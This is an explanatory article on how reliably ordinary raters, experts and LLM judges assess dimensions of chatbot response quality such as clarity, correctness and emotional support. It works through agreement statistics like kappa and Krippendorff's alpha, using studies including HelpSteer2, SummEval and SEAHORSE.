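# Which dimensions of response quality ordinary raters can reliably judge

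## What does it mean to judge a dimension of quality reliably?

Human evaluation of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of showing people the model's responses and recording their opinions. Developers use the results to compare models and to train them to produce more of what raters like. Many raters are "ordinary raters", meaning crowd workers paid by the task or users of the product, who have no special training in the subject of the response. Experts have training in the subject or in the rating task itself. Developers also use LLM judges, which are language models instructed to score or compare responses.

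A response can be easy to follow but out of date, or accurate but rude. Researchers call each aspect that raters score separately a dimension. A common view is that ordinary people judge style well and correctness poorly. Testing that view requires a careful definition of "well", because two raters can agree and both be wrong.

### Collecting ratings and training on them

Raters can score each response on a scale, choose the better of two responses, or mark whether a response contains an error. They can score or compare responses as a whole or on one dimension at a time. A preference rating is a single overall score or a choice of the better response.

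These formats yield different information, because a choice between responses shows which one is better but not whether either is good enough. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*, Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) had paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 1,200 answers to 300 questions from a Reddit forum. Each question had two answers by people and two by ChatGPT in different styles. The workers preferred one of the ChatGPT answers 83% of the time, but only 54.5% of the answers in the better-liked ChatGPT style earned the top mark for acceptability.

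Scoring many responses also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. Four responses to one prompt need four ratings but form six pairs, and ten responses form 45. For *HELPSTEER*, Nvidia's dataset of some 37,000 responses (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 annotators in the United States scored each response separately, from 0 to 4 on five dimensions. They had taken a training course that ended in a test on 35 sample responses, so they fall somewhere between ordinary raters and experts. Kamoda and colleagues also screened their raters, keeping 201 of 700 candidates, and "crowd workers" in research papers have often passed some kind of filter.

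Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning preference ratings into training. Raters compare responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each response a number r, and in the usual formulation the predicted probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

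Equal scores mean that either response is equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring response about an 88% chance. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that its responses score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's starting point. No step in this procedure checks the facts. The reward model learns only from the raters' choices, whatever their reasons, and Wang and colleagues warn that models trained on such data can pick up accidental habits, such as favouring length over substance. They collected separate scores for each dimension partly to avoid this.

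### The dimensions

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why there are seasons, and it replies: "Good question! Earth's path around the Sun is slightly oval. When we are nearer the Sun we get summer, and when we are farther away we get winter." The reply is friendly and easy to follow, but it is wrong, because the seasons come from the tilt of Earth's axis, and Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. The dimensions that studies most often use separate friendliness, clarity and accuracy.

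| Dimension | What the rater judges | The reply about seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity or coherence | Is the text easy to follow and free of contradictions? | Good |
| Tone | Is it polite and suited to the reader? | Good |
| Formality | Is it too casual or too stiff? | About right |
| Emotional support | Does it respond well to a person's distress? | Does not arise |
| Relevance | Does it address the question? | Good |
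| Length or verbosity | Is it terse or wordy? | Short |
| Complexity | How much education does a reader need? | Very little |
| Completeness | Is anything necessary missing? | Looks complete, omits the tilt |
| Correctness or factuality | Are the claims true? | Bad |
| Overall helpfulness or acceptability | Is it a good response, all in all? | Depends on whether the rater notices |

Labels that look uniform in a table can mean different things. Wang and colleagues defined a correct response as one that has no mistakes and covers everything the instruction required. In one of their sample items, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light in two sentences, and the response just copies the passage's opening sentence. Under the guidelines, it scores 4 out of 4 for coherence but 1 out of 4 for correctness, though nothing in it is false. Anyone who has read the passage can see what is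 wrong, but spotting the error about the seasons takes a rather different skill, and a study that counts both under "correctness" will report one figure for the two. Raters may also let a good overall impression influence their scores for the separate dimensions, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement is how closely raters' ratings of the same responses match each other. Accuracy is how closely their ratings match reference labels that someone established independently, for example by looking up the answer. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires only a second rater.

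The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses on which two raters coincide. Some of that coincidence would occur even if both were guessing, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each rater marked errors at their own overall rate but placed the marks at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement, and a negative value is worse than chance.

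If two raters check 100 answers for errors and agree on 94 of them, their kappa still depends heavily on how many answers they mark as containing errors.

| | Each rater flags 5 answers | Each rater flags 50 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 2 | 47 |
| Only one rater flags | 6 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 92 | 47 |
| Observed agreement, p_o | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Chance agreement, p_e | 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
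| Kappa | 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.5 = 0.88 |

The lower value reflects real disagreement about which answers to flag, so it is more than an artefact. Each rater flags 5 answers, but of the 8 answers that at least one of them flags, both flag only 2. Nearly all their agreement is on answers that neither flags.

Kappas can mislead when compared across sets of answers with different error rates, because kappa depends on the error rate as well as on the raters' skill. Suppose two raters each catch 80% of false answers (their sensitivity) and correctly leave 95% of true answers unmarked (their specificity), and their mistakes are independent. If half of the answers are false, the raters agree on 79% of all answers, with a kappa of about 0.58. If only 5% are false, the same raters agree on 89%, but kappa falls to about 0.33. A lower kappa for factual errors than for tone may therefore mean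 only that factual errors were rare in that set of answers.

High agreement can be just as misleading. Suppose that 40 of 100 answers are false, and that two raters both flag an answer as false only if it sounds hesitant. Ten answers sound hesitant, and all ten are false. The raters flag the same ten, so kappa is 1, but they catch only 10 of the 40 false answers, a sensitivity of 25%. They flag no true answers, so their specificity is 100%, and they judge 70 of the 100 answers correctly. If the ten hesitant answers had been true, kappa would still be 1 but sensitivity would be zero. Raters who share a misconception, for instance about the seasons, will produce the same pattern even if they are careful.

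Disagreement about facts limits how accurate raters can be. If two raters give opposite verdicts on a yes-or-no factual question, one of them is wrong, so two raters who differ on 30 of 100 answers must make at least 15 mistakes each on average. This is true whatever causes the disagreement. High agreement, however, is little evidence of accuracy until someone compares the verdicts with reference labels.

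Style is harder to fit into this scheme. Whether a text is clear depends partly on whether its readers find it clear, so agreement among ordinary readers is already good evidence of clarity. A study can still use trained raters' judgments as the reference label for tone, but "accuracy" then means agreement with a different group of people. Two readers can disagree about whether a reply is too casual without either being wrong.

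### Other measures of agreement

Basic kappa treats all disagreements alike. Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it counts a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 4. Fleiss' kappa extends basic kappa to more than two raters. Wang and colleagues obtained a value of 0.383 when groups of three volunteers ranked three models' responses by helpfulness.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings, and with categories as well as numbers. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. Some versions estimate the reliability of a single rater's scores, and others estimate the reliability of the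 average of several raters' scores, which is normally higher.

Values from different measures of agreement are not directly comparable. Even within one study, two measures can rank the same dimensions in opposite orders. In the data of Kamoda and colleagues, all three raters gave the same score for formality in 47% of cases and for overall acceptability in only 21%, but alpha was lower for formality (0.37) than for acceptability (0.48). Formality had a three-point scale and acceptability a four-point one, and three raters are more likely to choose the same score when they have fewer options.

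Pooling dimensions can make raters look more consistent than they are on any single one. In the same study, alpha was 0.74 for all four dimensions together but between 0.31 and 0.50 for each one separately. The likely reason is that two of the scales ran from 0 to 3 and the other two from −1 to 1. When the dimensions are pooled, the gap between typical scores on the different scales increases the disagreement expected by chance, which raises alpha.

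### What a rater is in a position to check

To judge a quality accurately, a rater needs some way of finding out about it. Economists studying shoppers classified qualities by whether and when a buyer can do this. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before purchase, from experience qualities, which the buyer learns about through use. Darby and Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which the buyer cannot reasonably judge even after use. *Credence attributes* (2010), a discussion paper from the Australian regulator Consumer Affairs Victoria, illustrates all three with an orange. A buyer can see its colour in the shop and learn its taste by eating it, but would have to pay for a test to learn about pesticide residues.

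Repairs and medical treatment are the classic examples of credence goods. Chiu and Karni (2020) note in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the customer can usually tell afterwards that the service solved the problem, but not whether it was necessary. For example, a car may run again after getting a new engine even if it didn't need one.

The same categories roughly apply to an LLM's responses. Clarity and tone are mostly search qualities, which anyone can judge by reading the text. Whether code runs or a recipe works is an experience quality. Whether the date of a battle is correct or a tax tip is sound is, for most readers, a credence quality. Raters are often in a worse position than users to judge a response. A user may cook the dish, but a crowd worker who only scores the recipe never finds out whether it works, so for that worker it is a credence quality.

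The boundaries also depend on the buyer. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, point out that a patient with a medical education may be able to tell whether a proposed treatment is necessary, in which case the problem may disappear. They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if knowledge protects the buyer. Sometimes a little knowledge is enough. For example, a rater who remembers that Christmas falls in the Australian summer can reject the reply about the seasons without looking anything up.

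How reliably raters judge a dimension also depends on their time and materials. Kamoda and colleagues gave workers ten web pages per question for checking facts and let them consult anything else. Workers took about 13 or 14 minutes per task of four answers, though some may have had several tasks open at once. A rater with thirty seconds and no sources is doing a different task, even if the form has the same box marked "factuality". For code, the most useful material may be a verifier, a procedure that checks a response against something outside the rater's impression, such as a test, a source or a known answer.

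Even a careful reader cannot check some claims from the text alone. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that cites an agency's "official notice" for an application deadline without showing the notice. The wording suggests authority, but the reader has nothing to inspect. Providing sources can help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants, who relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

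Even a rater who has the knowledge and materials to check a response may not use them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fictitious cases generated by an AI system, even though lawyers know how to look up a case.

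## Do raters agree more about style than about facts?

In most studies that report both, raters agree about facts at least as closely as about style. Part of the reason is how researchers set up the studies rather than what raters can judge. Agreement rises when the responses differ widely in quality, when raters have a source to check against, or when researchers discard conflicting ratings.

Some of the most detailed figures come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia's second dataset for training reward models. About 1,000 annotators from the data-labelling company Scale AI scored responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, with at least three annotators per response. The researchers filtered out prompts that contained code because the annotators had no expertise in programming. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by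 the square of its size.

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Correctness was far ahead of coherence from the start, so the later filtering did not create that order.

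Several things changed between the first and second columns. The researchers and Scale AI clarified the guidelines, for example on whether to consider earlier turns when rating coherence. If the first three annotators differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, two more scored the response, and only the three sets of ratings that agreed best went into the dataset. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so about a fifth probably needed the extra pair. At least two people reviewed each annotation, and Scale AI removed the work of annotators it did not trust or who often disagreed with others. For the final column, the researchers dropped every prompt with a response whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In all, they and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations.

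The last filter selects for agreement on helpfulness. Helpfulness and correctness scores correlate at 0.94, so agreement on correctness also rose, by 0.08. Agreement rose by 0.04 on coherence and by 0.01 each on complexity and verbosity.

Discarding outlying ratings raises agreement whether or not the outlier was wrong. Suppose three annotators score the reply that blames the seasons on Earth's distance from the Sun. Two miss the error and give it a 4, while the third knows that the tilt of Earth's axis causes the seasons and gives it a 0. Two more annotators join and also give it a 4, missing the error. Keeping the three closest ratings leaves 4, 4 and 4, so the remaining ratings agree perfectly but are all wrong. The same rule would also discard a careless 0 for a good reply, and nobody can tell from the final dataset's kappa which of the two happened.

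### When nearly every response is good

Coherence scores in HelpSteer2 had little room to vary. They averaged 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, while correctness averaged 2.96 with a standard deviation of 1.27. This problem, known as restricted range, lowers chance-corrected agreement even if raters give very similar scores. Quadratic weighted kappa can be written as

kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

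where D_o is the average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same response, and D_e is the average squared gap expected by chance. If both raters use the scale in the same way, D_e is twice the variance of the scores. That makes it about 3.2 for correctness but only 0.84 for coherence, so a gap of one point costs coherence nearly four times as much.

Working backwards from the final kappas gives a D_o of about 0.67 for correctness and 0.48 for coherence. On this rough estimate, the annotators' scores were closer together on coherence, despite its much lower kappa. (If the published standard deviations describe averages over three annotators rather than individual scores, the two gaps are about equal.) The low kappa means that coherence scores distinguished these particular responses poorly, but it isn't evidence that the annotators would fail to recognize a jumbled text.

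Restricted range can make percentage agreement and alpha rank two dimensions in opposite orders. For *SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google dataset of some 96,000 summaries in six languages, trained full-time raters answered yes, no or unsure to six questions about each summary. Pairs of raters gave the same answer 89% of the time about grammar, but only 73% of the time about attribution (whether the article supports everything in the summary). Yet alpha was 0.35 for grammar and 0.47 for attribution. These figures imply that chance would produce about 83% agreement on grammar, because most summaries passed, but only about 49% on attribution. Alpha can still be high when answers vary little. Most summaries also passed the question about needless repetition, but repetition is easy to recognize, and raters agreed 97% of the time, with an alpha of 0.87.

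*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which two annotators scored models' output on German claims from 0 to 10. They agreed less about the coherence of the models' justifications (an alpha of −0.04) than about their correctness (0.42). Across all the ratings, 73% of pairs of scores were within one point, so the negative alpha may overstate how much the annotators disagreed about coherence.

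Some researchers use Gwet's AC1, which depends less than kappa does on how common each answer is. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question about completeness in 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.41, but AC1 on the same answers was 0.85. Raters can therefore look much more reliable in a study that reports AC1 than in one that reports kappa.

Another remedy is to add bad responses. In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) had crowd workers and students rate news summaries in eight languages. In earlier experiments, agreement on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance had been close to zero, and the researchers suspected that raters could not distinguish the four. In an earlier round of data collection, scores had also been too tightly clustered. The researchers therefore asked raters to judge only coherence and completeness,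 and deliberately damaged a third of the summaries, for instance by shuffling sentences or swapping names. Average alpha was then 0.40 for coherence and 0.47 for completeness. Because the researchers made both changes together, the improvement cannot be credited to either one alone.

### Crowd workers and experts on the same summaries

HelpSteer2 has no independent reference labels, so its agreement figures don't show whether the annotators were right. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) allows a partial check because two groups rated the same summaries separately. It has 1,600 summaries, produced by 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 news articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on the same four dimensions that Mondshine and colleagues later tried. The factual dimension, consistency, requires the article to support every statement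 in the summary. All the raters could see the article.

Each crowd worker had at least 10,000 approved tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and the pay averaged $12 an hour. All three experts had written about summarization, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis.

When raters worked alone, the crowd workers agreed with each other slightly more than the experts did (alpha of 0.49 versus 0.41). But the two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated, so at least one group was consistently judging something other than what the researchers had asked for.

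In a second round, the experts rechecked summaries on which their scores differed by more than 2 points, and they could see one another's earlier scores. Their alpha rose to 0.71. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure may pull scores towards the group's average, and they urged the experts to stay critical. The crowd workers had no second round, so the gap between 0.71 and 0.49 is poor evidence that experts are more reliable.

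Examples picked out by the researchers show how the groups differed. Several summaries describe a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace while a tourist was filming. One falsely claims that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". On average, the experts gave it 2.0 for consistency, but the crowd workers gave it 3.4, not much below the 3.8 they gave an accurate summary of the same article. A third summary got the facts right but repeated words, ending one sentence with "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 for consistency, less than they gave the summary with the false statement, apparently because they mistook poor style for factual error. These hand-picked examples can't show how often this happened, but they fit the near-zero correlation.

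The experts also agreed more on some dimensions than on others. In *SummEval*'s published ratings, *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found an expert alpha of 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. Restricted range is unlikely to explain why agreement was higher on consistency than on fluency, because the experts' median score was 4 or 5 for about 90% of summaries on both dimensions. That figure comes from a sample of 1,280 of the summaries in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026). Whether an article supports a statement may be a more definite question than whether a sentence reads well. Relevance is less definite still, because it depends on what a reader considers important.

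### The halo effect

The crowd workers agreed about equally on all four dimensions. Narayanan (2026) calculates an alpha between 0.49 and 0.51 for each in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, a reanalysis with LLM judges. Fabbri and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which each worker formed one impression of a summary and used it for all four scores.

A halo effect can raise or lower agreement. If raters share an overall impression, they will agree even on dimensions that none of them has checked. For example, they will all give a fluent summary high scores for accuracy. If their overall impressions differ, they will also disagree on dimensions where they would otherwise have agreed.

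One way to look for the effect is to treat a group's scores on two dimensions as if from two raters and calculate alpha between them. Haldar and colleagues found an average of 0.45 for the crowd workers and 0.05 for the experts. A high value alone would be weak evidence of the effect, because a poor summarizer may write summaries that are both clumsy and inaccurate. But the experts rated the same summaries and told the dimensions apart.

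The halo effect cannot explain all of the disagreement between the crowd workers and the experts. If the crowd workers had simply given a sound overall judgment four times, their overall scores should have matched the experts', but Narayanan reports a correlation of only 0.07 between the two.

In HelpSteer2, the correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness might also be a halo effect, with annotators scoring one overall impression twice. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that accuracy matters more to helpfulness once nearly every response is coherent. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. If there was a halo effect, the high kappa for correctness partly measures agreement about whether a response was good in general.

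Researchers can weaken the correlation between dimensions by having raters judge each one in a separate task, but this costs more, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of methods for evaluating generated text.

### Sources and training

Raters can settle factual questions more easily when they have a source to check. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025), three raters with experience in the field scored 700 summaries of product reviews and specifications on seven dimensions. In the first round, they agreed most on faithfulness to the product information, with an alpha of 0.79, followed by fluency at 0.73 and coherence at 0.67. The researchers attribute the high agreement on faithfulness to the product data, which raters could use to verify claims. The lowest alpha was 0.61, for specificity,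 or how detailed a summary was.

In a second round, the raters discussed every score on which they differed by 2 points or more until they were within 1 point. Alpha rose to 0.91 for faithfulness and 0.84 for specificity. The procedure guarantees much of that gain, so first-round alpha is a better measure of how clear the dimensions were.

Raters can also find it easier to check an answer against a document than to decide whether the answer is correct. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policy using retrieved documents. Three raters agreed more on groundedness, or how well the documents supported the answer (alpha of 0.89), than on correctness (0.69). They were unanimous on 90% of answers for groundedness and 56% for correctness. The test covered only 43 answers, so these figures are uncertain.

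Raters can misjudge facts even when they have the source. SummEval's crowd workers had the article but still gave the manhole summary a middling score for consistency.

Training can make raters agree more by giving them the same rules. Before joining *SEAHORSE*, raters scored 20 to 30 summaries for which the researchers had already decided the right answers. Those who did badly received feedback and practised on 10 to 20 more. This kind of training can improve accuracy on questions that have objectively right answers. On a question such as how many grammatical slips are acceptable in a summary, it mainly teaches raters a shared convention.

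### Comparing the studies

For each study, the table lists one dimension of style or structure and one of fact or content. It uses Attri and colleagues' first round of ratings and the final versions of the other datasets.

| Study | Raters | Measure | Style or structure | Fact or content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Vetted annotators | Quadratic weighted kappa | Coherence 0.43 | Correctness 0.79 |
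| Narayanan, on SummEval | Five crowd workers | Ordinal alpha | Fluency 0.49 | Consistency 0.51 |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, on SummEval | Three experts | Ordinal alpha | Fluency 0.59 | Consistency 0.80 |
| *SEAHORSE* | Trained full-time raters | Alpha | Grammar 0.35, repetition 0.87 | Attribution 0.47 |
| Attri and colleagues | Three experienced raters | Alpha | Fluency 0.73 | Faithfulness 0.79 |
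| Mondshine and colleagues | Crowd workers and students | Interval alpha | Coherence 0.40 | Completeness 0.47 |
| *Unjamming Deferrals* | Three raters | Ordinal alpha | None reported | Groundedness 0.89, correctness 0.69 |

Figures from different rows are not comparable. The 0.79 for HelpSteer2 and the 0.80 for SummEval's experts come from different measures, and different procedures raised each figure. Wang and colleagues discarded many ratings, while SummEval's experts revised theirs after seeing one another's. The scales and the mix of good and bad responses also vary. Comparisons within a row are safer because the same people rated the same texts, although the texts may still have varied more on one dimension than on the other.

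The right-hand column is also a mixture. Most of its entries concern whether a text matches a document that the raters could read, and completeness is not about truth. HelpSteer2 comes closest to everyday judgments of a chatbot's claims, since over 95% of its prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. But its guidelines derive from those of the first HelpSteer dataset, in which omissions as well as errors lowered the correctness rating. Annotators can often spot an omission without knowing whether the claims are true.

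## Can ordinary raters judge clarity, tone and emotional support?

Disagreement about tone is hard to interpret because raters may be answering two different questions. Suppose someone writes that a friend has cancelled dinner for the third time, and a chatbot replies, "That sounds really disappointing. She obviously doesn't value your friendship." Some raters may judge whether the reply feels comforting, and each rater is the authority on how it feels to them. Others may judge whether the reply does a particular thing, such as presenting a guess about the friend's motives as fact. Researchers can check this second kind of judgment against the judgments of trained raters.

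When crowd workers rate emotional support, they are usually judging responses to someone else's problem and can only guess how that person would feel about them. When rating clarity, they know whether a text felt easy to read, but they can be wrong about whether they understood it.

### Clarity

In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested crowd workers on the kind of answers that AI search engines write from the documents they find. For each of 65 topics, they used six answers of about 250 words, three by people and three by OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited 420 English speakers through Prolific to compare answers in pairs, with five workers per pair, and collected 47,320 judgments on seven dimensions. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha before and after the researchers removed roughly the least competent quarter of workers.

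| Dimension | Which response... | All workers | After removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | is easier to follow? | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Stylistic coherence | has a more consistent writing style? | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Internal consistency | is clearer about how different views fit together? | 0.14 | 0.42 |
| Topical correctness | better answers the query? | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Broad coverage | looks at more aspects of the topic? | 0.28 | 0.44 |
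| Deep coverage | explains things in more detail? | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Overall quality | is better overall? | 0.17 | 0.39 |

"Topical correctness" does not mean factual correctness. Gienapp and colleagues left out factual correctness and consistency with sources because both require closely comparing the response with its sources. They also left out two dimensions they call clarity, which depend on what the user needs to know. The question about which response is easier to follow comes closest to clarity in the everyday sense.

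Workers agreed more about coverage than about ease of reading, but the removals roughly halved the gap. Some of the rise in alpha is automatic, because the researchers estimated each worker's competence partly from agreement with other workers. Workers also agreed less when they scored single responses instead of comparing two, with alpha averaging only 0.21 even after the same correction.

The workers' verdicts in this study showed little sign of the halo effect that may have blurred the crowd workers' ratings in *SummEval*. Verdicts on which response was easier to follow had a correlation of only 0.18 with verdicts on which covered more aspects. GPT-4o distinguished the dimensions less well. When it judged all seven at once, its verdicts on each dimension had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.81 with its verdicts on the others. It also agreed poorly with the workers' combined verdicts,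 with an alpha of at most 0.16.

Three of the researchers served as experts, but only on 30 pairs that the crowd had found hard to decide. The experts barely agreed with each other on any dimension (alphas from −0.14 to 0.10), so the answers in these pairs were probably too similar for anyone to rank. The study reports agreement within each group but not between the crowd and the experts, so it shows that workers can be fairly consistent about which text is easier to follow, but not whether trained readers would agree with them.

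*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) includes a small comparison in which crowd workers and three experts rated 50 conversations for fluency (whether the responses were easy to understand) and relevance. The crowd's weighted kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.35 for fluency and 0.56 for relevance. The experts' typical kappas with each other were 0.28 and 0.49, so on these two dimensions the crowd agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

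### Feeling that a text is clear and understanding it

A comprehension test is a stricter check on clarity than a second opinion. In *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 150 crowd workers without medical training read plain-language summaries of 50 scientific abstracts, with one summary by a person and six by an LLM for each abstract. The workers rated the LLM's summaries about as simple and coherent as the human ones, but they answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human ones. Their recall did not differ significantly between the two kinds of summary.

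In the 459 annotations that passed stricter checks, workers who found a summary simpler still tended to understand it slightly better. A rise of one standard deviation in rated simplicity went with a rise of only 0.037 in the normalized comprehension score. The ratings were also noisy, since those checks excluded two thirds of the annotations. Noise may have hidden a real difference in how clear the summaries seemed, although the comprehension test detected a difference in the same data.

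In a later experiment, reported in *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 lay readers read three health summaries written by experts and three that an LLM had tailored to their questions. The tailored summaries scored higher on both perceived quality and comprehension. But they always came last, and readers had questioned a chatbot about the research before reading them, which may itself have improved their understanding. Readers' ratings on dimensions meant to be distinct correlated at 0.72 for the expert summaries and 0.80 for the tailored ones, which suggests that readers were mostly reporting one overall impression.

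Readability formulas, which rely on features such as word and sentence length, cannot establish how clear a text is. In Guo and colleagues' study, three formulas rated the LLM summaries as easier to read than the human ones, but people understood the LLM summaries less well. In the search study by Gienapp and colleagues, a formula put GPT-4o's answers at university level and the human answers at high-school level, but crowd workers found GPT-4o's easier to follow. Both cases suggest that clarity depends on more than short words and sentences.

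### Empathy

Fluency and relevance were only 2 of the 21 components of empathic communication that Kumar and colleagues studied. The components came from four sets of questions, each applied to 50 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another responded. Three experts, a group of crowd workers and three LLMs answered the same questions. Most raters had little or no training. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, comparing the crowd workers' and LLMs' ratings with the median of the three experts' ratings.

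Across the 21 components, the median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowd, but its detailed results yield 0.33. A median of three ratings is less noisy than one expert's ratings, so Gemini's slightly higher figure does not mean that it outperformed an expert. The table shows a selection of components.

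| What raters judged | Expert with expert | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Turning the talk to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
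| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Making the person feel cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Showing understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The experts agreed most on behaviour with visible markers, such as questions, which usually end in a question mark, and advice, which contains a suggestion. The crowd also did better on these components, though still much worse than the experts. This pattern held even within a single set of conversations, where the crowd's kappa was 0.34 for practical advice but between 0.14 and 0.20 for six questions about how the response would make the other person feel.

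The crowd workers passed the researchers' threshold for high agreement only on warmth. Those who rated warmth had an hour of training, but so did those who rated exploration, whose kappa was well below the experts'. Training alone therefore probably does not explain the result on warmth.

The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. In one conversation, a supporter replied "Yea, we all wish things were different...". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Only one of four crowd workers called it dismissive. The others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged elaboration or demonstrated understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding, but no two experts ever disagreed in that way.

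Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers give credit for good intentions. That could explain why the workers missed dismissiveness, since a clumsy attempt at comfort can be well meant and still dismissive.

On the six questions about feelings, however, the experts may be the wrong reference. The people who had sought support also rated how the responses made them feel. The crowd's ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with theirs, while the experts' had only 0.11, even though the experts agreed fairly well with each other. The researchers caution that politeness may have inflated both the crowd's and the support-seekers' ratings, which would make them look more alike than they were. Even so, matching the experts is not good evidence that a human or LLM rater knows how a response felt to the person who received it.

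### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A response can comfort someone and also strengthen a mistaken belief. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) separated three kinds of behaviour in responses to people in distress. Soothing includes acknowledging feelings ("It sounds like you felt hurt and disappointed"), calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframing offers another way to see the situation, for example by asking whether the other person had different reasons. Endorsing means agreeing with the user's account of who is to blame or why something happened, or intensifying their emotions, as in "They clearly don't respect you."

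The researchers collected about 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered each post three times: once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two LLM judges scored the responses. Scores for endorsing and soothing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a warm tone did not predict whether a response endorsed the user's view.

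The ordinary raters were 94 American adults from Prolific, who each read one post and its three responses. They marked whether each of nine behaviours, three for each kind, was present and how strong it was. About three of them rated each of the 90 responses. Two experts from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of those responses. The sensitivity and specificity in the table compare the ordinary raters' majority verdicts with the experts' verdicts in cases where both experts agreed.

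| Measure | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one lay rater (intraclass correlation) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Lay sensitivity | 86% | 67% | 60% |
| Lay specificity | 59% | 80% | 86% |
| Lay average with expert average (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Expert with expert (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LLM judges with expert average (kappa) | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.65 | 0.63, 0.65 |

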